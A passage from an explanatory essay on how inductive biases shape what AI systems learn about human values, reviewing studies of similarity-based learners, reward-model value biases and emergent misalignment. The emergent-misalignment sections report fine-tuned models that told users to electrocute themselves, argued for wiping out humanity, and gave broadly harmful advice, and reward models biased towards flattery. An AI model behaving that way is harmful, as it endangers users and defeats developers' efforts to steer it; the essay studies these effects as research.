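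The learner was a simple statistical program that took its measure of similarity from one of about 20 language models. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten available actions, received a noisy version of the average human rating, and updated its predictions. It learned on 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

To see how similarity affects the predictions, suppose the program has rated two actions at y₁ and y₂. In a simplified case that Wynn and her co-authors work out, a new action has similarity c to each of them, they have similarity s to each other, and the prediction for the new action is

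c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s)

If both ratings are −1, c is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the prediction is −0.8. A program that sets c to 0.1 instead predicts −0.13, so it will probably predict little harm from the new action. An error of 0.5 in s changes the prediction less, to −1.2 or −0.6 depending on the direction of the error. Knowing which new cases resemble the old ones is therefore most important.

The experiments supported this. The more closely a language model's similarities matched people's, the better the program did on unseen actions. For morality, the correlation with the program's average score was 0.63, or 0.77 when the researchers compared only similarities between old and new actions. Results were weaker for some other qualities. For how difficult an action was, human-like similarity didn't help with unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from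 person to person.

The evidence on safety during learning is more mixed. Programs with more human-like similarities made fewer choices rated below 50 for six of the ten qualities, but slightly more for the other four, including morality. The researchers explain that the additional choices were rated just below 50 and these programs made far fewer very bad choices.

They also compared human similarity with a deliberately silly measure, which treated two actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long.

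| What the program had to learn | Similarity used | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Morality | Length | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Length | Human | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

(Bad choices are out of 1,000. For length, a "bad" choice is a short description.)

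Human similarity was much better for learning morality, and similarity in length was better for learning length, at least during the learning phase. On new actions, similarity in length did badly even at predicting length, which the researchers attributed to a few unlucky ways of dividing the actions. In separate simulations, a program whose similarities were too far from the right ones did worse than one that ignored similarity.

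Every model improved when Wynn and colleagues gradually moved its similarities towards the human ones, which is evidence against the worry that the better language models were just better at everything. A more serious worry is that people may have drawn on moral judgements when they judged similarity. Stealing a coin and refusing to pay a taxi driver may seem alike mainly because both are dishonest. If so, the human similarities already contained part of the answer that the program was supposed to learn.

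The effect was also small for systems that had already learned a lot about people. When nine chatbots did the task in words, most averaged less than one immoral choice, and the correlation between human-like similarity and average score was 0.1. The researchers attribute the weak correlation to a ceiling effect, since the chatbots had hardly any room to improve.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied which values are close together for language models. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. They trained copies of four other models, each copy on one of 49 of these values, and measured how each copy's support for all 66 changed. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation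 of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the two values predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible maximum of about 0.89.

Values that sound alike to people can be far apart for a model, and unrelated-sounding values can be close. For example, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A designer who expects a model to generalise according to how similar the written descriptions sound is using the wrong measure of similarity.

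### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

Designers would have less to worry about if the world pushed learners towards particular concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that very different learners will converge on much the same concepts because those concepts efficiently summarise the world they share. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, will soon recognise it as a distinct thing after moving somewhere cold. If the hypothesis is true, a machine that learns about people should end up with something like our concept of cruelty. Crind would not help it summarise how people act, because nothing else about cruel and kind acts changes in 2036.

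Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. A machine might share our concept of freedom without giving freedom the same weight that Anna does. People from different cultures also weigh freedom differently, but they can argue about it, which suggests that they share the concept.

There is some evidence that language models converge on similar concepts. When Liu and colleagues compared which values were close together across their models, the average correlation was 0.84. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn to separate different kinds of moral concern during their initial training, much as people do. But these models learned from text written by people, so they could have picked up our concepts from it. The convergence is useful to anyone who wants to describe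 human values with such a model, but it is weak evidence that a learner not trained on human text would find the same concepts.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for more detailed agreement with human psychology. Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into six kinds and predicts that they form two clusters. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. For each kind, Reblitz-Richardson found a direction in the models' internal activity that separated moral sentences from neutral ones. The six directions were distinct but related, with an average similarity of 0.26 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average for a comparable set of non-moral concepts was 0.013.

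The pattern was consistent across three models, though all came from one laboratory. It did not show the two predicted groups, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. But there are only ten ways to split six things into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten. The test therefore could not have strongly supported the theory, and we can learn little from its failure to do so.

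Other results count against convergence. Children of two or three usually apply a new noun to objects of the same shape, apparently because they have learned that nouns tend to group objects by shape. This is an overhypothesis, like the expectation that most rules forbid acts. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that models trained to predict sequences could retrieve the examples without forming the general expectation. Some image classifiers have also relied on texture where people rely on shape. In Wynn and colleagues' study, GPT-4 matched human similarity judgments better than the other language models did, but the correlation was only 0.40. GPT-4 is now old, and we can't say how far 0.40 falls short without knowing how well two groups of people would agree.

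These results suggest that language models share many moral distinctions with people but don't always relate them in the same way. A convincing test of the hypothesis would need learners that had never read human moral language. Researchers could train them on video, for instance, and check whether they grouped acts of cruelty together and extended the group to new cases as people do. They could also test the human description by asking people to judge similarity while setting morality aside, then checking whether those judgments still predicted moral ratings of unfamiliar actions.

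Neither experiment would rule out crind by logic alone. We can ask Anna whether tormenting a cat in 2037 would be wrong, and she will say yes. But a skeptic could claim that her word "wrong" also changes its meaning in 2036. To reject that claim, we have to assume that she uses words as other people do.

### When people's own concepts differ

People don't all use words alike, though. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that individuals, communities and historical periods may pick out different categories, each useful to the people who have them. Suppose Anna puts the similarity between leaving a dog alone all day and leaving a child alone at 0.8, while her sister puts it at 0.2. Both rate leaving the child alone at −1. A learner that uses each sister's own similarities predicts that Anna would rate leaving the dog at −0.8 and her sister would rate it at −0.2. A learner that uses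 the average similarity predicts −0.5 for both, which differs by 0.3 from the prediction based on each sister's own similarity.

Learning which actions each person considers similar takes many judgments. The 50 actions in Wynn and colleagues' study make 1,225 pairs, and each participant judged 140, so one person would have to complete the survey about nine times to cover every pair. A learner could start from the average judgments and ask Anna only about pairs on which people tend to disagree, but this assumes that her views are unusual only on those pairs.

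Concepts also change over time. Before the 1970s, English had no common term for sexual harassment, so a rule against it would have looked like a long list of unrelated complaints. The new term made the rule short. An observer limited to the concepts of 1960 would have counted the objection to sexual harassment as a complicated value, or missed it, even though many of the people affected already knew that something was wrong.

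When we want to predict Anna, we can use whichever description predicts her best. Choosing a description is harder when a helper has to act for both sisters. The helper could know exactly how each of them thinks about dogs and children and still have to decide whose way of thinking to follow. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises the corresponding question about Moral Twin Earth. A visitor who knew everything about what is wrong in our sense and in the twins' sense would still have to decide which sense to consult before acting.

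## Whether more data makes the assumption matter less

Statisticians often say that enough data will swamp a prior, which is true only of data that the competing hypotheses predict differently. The usual ways of collecting data about values often produce little of it, so an observer who questioned Anna and her sister for years might still depend on a starting assumption.

### How much data it takes

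Suppose a simplicity prior puts the true hypothesis about Anna at a disadvantage of 20 bits, or about a million to one. If the true hypothesis gives her choosing a certain option a probability of q and its rival gives it r, each such choice shifts the odds towards the truth by an average, in bits, of

q log₂(q / r) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − r))

Dividing 20 by this number gives a rough idea of how many choices the observer has to see before the two hypotheses are level.

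| Probability under the true hypothesis | Probability under the rival | Average shift per choice | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5 bits | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits | 38 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.007 bits | about 2,800 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No number is enough |

So even a terrible prior does little harm when the hypotheses make clearly different predictions. But real records mix these cases. If only one choice in a hundred is like the second row and the rest are like the last, the observer needs about 3,800 choices. The observer could learn more from a single question about the flight and the train than from a year of commutes. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it.

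Neural networks have an inductive bias rather than a stated prior. They tend to learn some generalisations over others that fit the training data equally well. This bias can come from the network's design, the training method or earlier training. Developers rarely choose it deliberately, so it acts as an unstated structural assumption that researchers have to discover by experiment.

### Freedom and love

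In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a reward model's scores still depend on the language model it was built from after training on human preferences. They compared ten leading public reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

The researchers gave each reward model a question with a one-word answer, recorded the score, and ranked the words by score. Half of the 54 questions were versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the other half asked for the worst thing. They classified the words using lists that psychologists had compiled and tested. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

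For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, as we would expect if the scores reflect something like values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both families favoured communion in their top ten words, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly, averaging five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

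A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so some of those scores may reflect the words themselves more than any value.

Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the language models themselves, even before any training to follow instructions. To compare a Gemma model with a Llama model, they gave each word a score of

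½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word and q the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma answers "Love" with probability 0.6 and Llama with 0.2, the score is −0.44. A nonsense word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million scores almost zero, although the ratio between its probabilities is much larger. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

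### Training on identical data

The public reward models differed in both their training data and their base models. The researchers therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and comparisons for both and the usual Bradley-Terry formula. They used one collection of about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from another.

In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through. The models had not yet seen every comparison once by then, so they kept receiving new data but did not come much closer together. Across the separate runs, larger samples left smaller gaps, while the choice of collection made little difference. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

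A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow at all during the run with 77,000 comparisons, and its gaps with both other models remained after 106,000. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developers had used a training method that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

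Christian and colleagues point out that they tracked only agency and communion during training, and that correcting many values at once might take more data. They trained only small models, and one-word answers limit the questions one can ask, although earlier work with longer answers found similar patterns. The models date from 2024, so the figure of 100,000 is a poor guide to what a current system would need. The controlled comparison is still strong evidence that two networks can end up with different values after learning from the same human choices.

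We would expect such slow progress if few of the comparisons were informative. Somebody who picks the better of two answers about spreadsheets reveals nothing about freedom and love. If one comparison in a thousand is relevant, 100,000 comparisons include only 100 relevant ones. Christian and colleagues didn't measure this share, but a study of language models provides some evidence that it is low.

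### When the comparisons hardly mention values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions expressed in language models' answers during training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92 per cent agreement.

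Most of the change came early, in the stage when the models learned to imitate example answers. One set of examples came from real conversations with a chatbot, and 72 per cent of its relevant answers were neutral. Within the first tenth of that stage, training on this set raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Another set, which leaned towards supportive answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Developers use both sets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions about immigration.

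Training on popular preference datasets then changed much less, though one method still made supportive answers about climate change 27 points more likely. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in length, tone or style, and seldom in the opinion they expressed.

To see whether better data would help, Bhatia and colleagues generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and labelled one side as preferred. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, raised the probability of support for immigration by 53 points when the labels favoured support. When the labels favoured opposition, a view the model had rarely expressed, the model moved only part of the way. Its opinions barely changed in either direction under the standard method, which trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning.

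The standard recipe penalises the system for moving away from the original model. As with sycophancy, an answer that was rare before training can therefore stay rare even if it earns a higher reward. More comparisons can make the estimate of the reward more accurate, but they don't weaken the penalty. So unlike a prior under Bayes' rule, the original model doesn't lose influence as data accumulates. Bhatia and colleagues got larger changes when they weakened the penalty, so developers partly decide how far the data can shift the model.

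Comparisons can also contain a strong but misleading signal. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites an analysis of open preference datasets in which the longer answer won 56 to 63 per cent of the time, and reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. People may like long answers, or they may like thorough ones, which tend to be longer. More comparisons of the same kind may not separate these explanations. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on removing them.

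*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) penalises a reward model when its internal activity reveals which answer is longer. The paper uses "inductive bias" to mean correlations in the data, such as those involving length. The penalty adds the structural assumption that length has no value in itself, which is usually sensible but would be wrong for someone who had asked for a short answer.

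### Bad medical advice

In the best-known example of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then told some users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), who used the effect to study inductive bias in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict this kind of result.

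Training examples of bad medical advice fit both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful in general". Models trained on them adopt the second rule. In one group's early experiments, a model trained on 6,000 such examples gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

Fine-tuning usually scores only the model's answers and takes the questions as given, so more medical examples don't help it distinguish a narrow rule of giving bad medical advice from a general rule of giving bad advice. Both rules predict the same bad answers to medical questions. A person might also notice that every example was medical, and count that as evidence for the narrow rule. If a generally harmful adviser were equally likely to be talking about any of 12 topics, the size principle would favour the narrow rule by about 10¹⁰⁸ to 1 after 100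 medical examples.

In the early experiments, adding good advice on other subjects was a poor way to break the tie between the hypotheses. The model still became harmful in general when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. With much less of it, the model hardly became harmful in general, but it hardly learned to give bad medical advice either. An ideal Bayesian learner would have learned the narrow rule, since the mixed data clearly favour it. A network can therefore keep an inductive bias even when its data distinguish the hypotheses.

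Soligo and colleagues obtained the narrow rule by giving the model material from other fields while it learned from the medical examples, and penalising it for changing its predictions on that material. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. In the early experiments, a strong enough penalty produced a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. So the network could learn the narrow rule, but ordinary training led it to the general one.

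The researchers compared the two solutions by treating each as an adjustment to the original model. For efficiency, they scaled each adjustment up and down and measured the loss, meaning the error on the training examples, at every size. An efficient adjustment achieves a low loss while staying small. For stability, they replaced an adjustment x with

√(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much noise there is. At ε = 0.6, for instance, 80 per cent of the original adjustment remains. The general solution had a lower loss even when they compared both solutions at their best sizes, and its loss rose more slowly as they added noise. When they removed the penalty from a narrowly harmful model and continued training, it became harmful in general. The conference paper adds that the general solution has more influence on text of the kind that models learn from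 in pretraining.

It is still unclear why the general solution fits better on medical questions, where both rules give the same answer. Perhaps the narrow rule needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and the test sometimes fails. Suppose a narrow model gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 98 per cent of questions, but only 0.001 on the 2 per cent it fails to recognise as medical. Its average loss, the mean of −ln(probability), is 0.24. A generally harmful model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.85 has a lower loss, 0.16, although it does worse on 98 per cent of questions. However, modern language models should rarely fail to recognise a medical question.

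Alternatively, the data may have come from something like the general rule, because a language model wrote the bad advice after a short instruction to be subtly harmful. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found broad misalignment after training on chemistry answers that people had posted online, particularly the most downvoted ones.

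### Doubts about the effect

Some of the reported misalignment depends on how researchers measure it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers using different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, and got misalignment rates between 3.7 and 12.9 per cent. After they trained a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Unusual training may weaken some of a model's earlier safety training without teaching it to be harmful.

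Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained copies on the same questions with good answers, and these copies showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject therefore isn't enough to cause the effect. But the good answers weren't strange, so strange answers could still be part of the cause. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

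Superficial features of the data matter too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) alternately trained a model on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and training on risky advice worked again. They also found no internal change that reliably coincided with the misbehaviour. Their results confirm that emergent misalignment happens, but cast doubt on claims about how quickly it comes and goes.

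Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that models learn to be harmful in general. They rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Such changes of format cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average across their experiments. They also used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the training examples. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful the further away the question was, with an average correlation of −0.73.

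They also challenge the claim by Soligo and colleagues that different kinds of harmful training produce the same internal direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model cut its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent.

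If Li and colleagues are right, the networks' bias looks more like smoothness than a preference for simple rules, meaning that a model tends to treat questions alike when they produce similar activity inside it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a model could learn something broad that affects nearby questions most. But paraphrasing a question or adding a few random characters to the end could change how harmful the answer was, and distance in the model's activity hardly predicted these changes.

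In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the general solution was an accident of how researchers usually train models. They trained one model on risky financial advice using 29 different schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. None fitted the financial examples as well as the usual schedule while causing less harm elsewhere. The apparent differences between schedules also shrank as the researchers used more test questions.

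This supports the view that the bias isn't just an accident of one schedule. But Zhang and colleagues tested only one model on one dataset, and all their runs may have ended up near the same solution. Soligo and colleagues had already shown that a narrow solution exists, so when Zhang and colleagues didn't find one by changing the schedule, they mainly showed that it is hard to reach without a penalty or better data.

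### Whether these biases suit human values

Together, these experiments are good evidence that networks have strong inductive biases that can survive a lot of training. They give little reason to expect that these biases match the structure of human values. If the biases did match, developers could rely on them to settle whatever the data left open.

The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical comparisons can't both be right about how Anna weighs freedom against love, and perhaps neither is. We also can't assume that we can identify the better one by its benchmark score, because the ten public models differed in the same way even though all were highly rated.

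Soligo and colleagues use "efficient" to mean that a small adjustment to the network achieves a low loss. Whether it does depends on what the network has already learned, and so partly on what people have written. People write a great deal about villains, and villainy may be easy for a network to represent if it predicts this writing well, but that isn't evidence about what people want. Broad generalisation can also be useful. The same bias might make a model honest about everything after training on a few honest answers.

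The model that Gupta and colleagues trained on unpopular tastes is a more worrying case. In one answer from a dataset of this kind, the speaker likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such answers made some of the model's other answers harmful, though hardly anyone would conclude from a taste like this that the speaker was dangerous.

The case of bad medical advice is less clear. Most of us would think someone who knowingly gave thousands of patients harmful advice was probably dangerous in other ways too, so the general rule may be closer to a human inference than it first seems. Researchers could test this by showing people the same examples and asking how the adviser would behave outside medicine. If people's answers matched the network's behaviour, that behaviour would reflect some of our expectations about bad doctors, but developers would still have to ask Anna what she wants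 from a good doctor.
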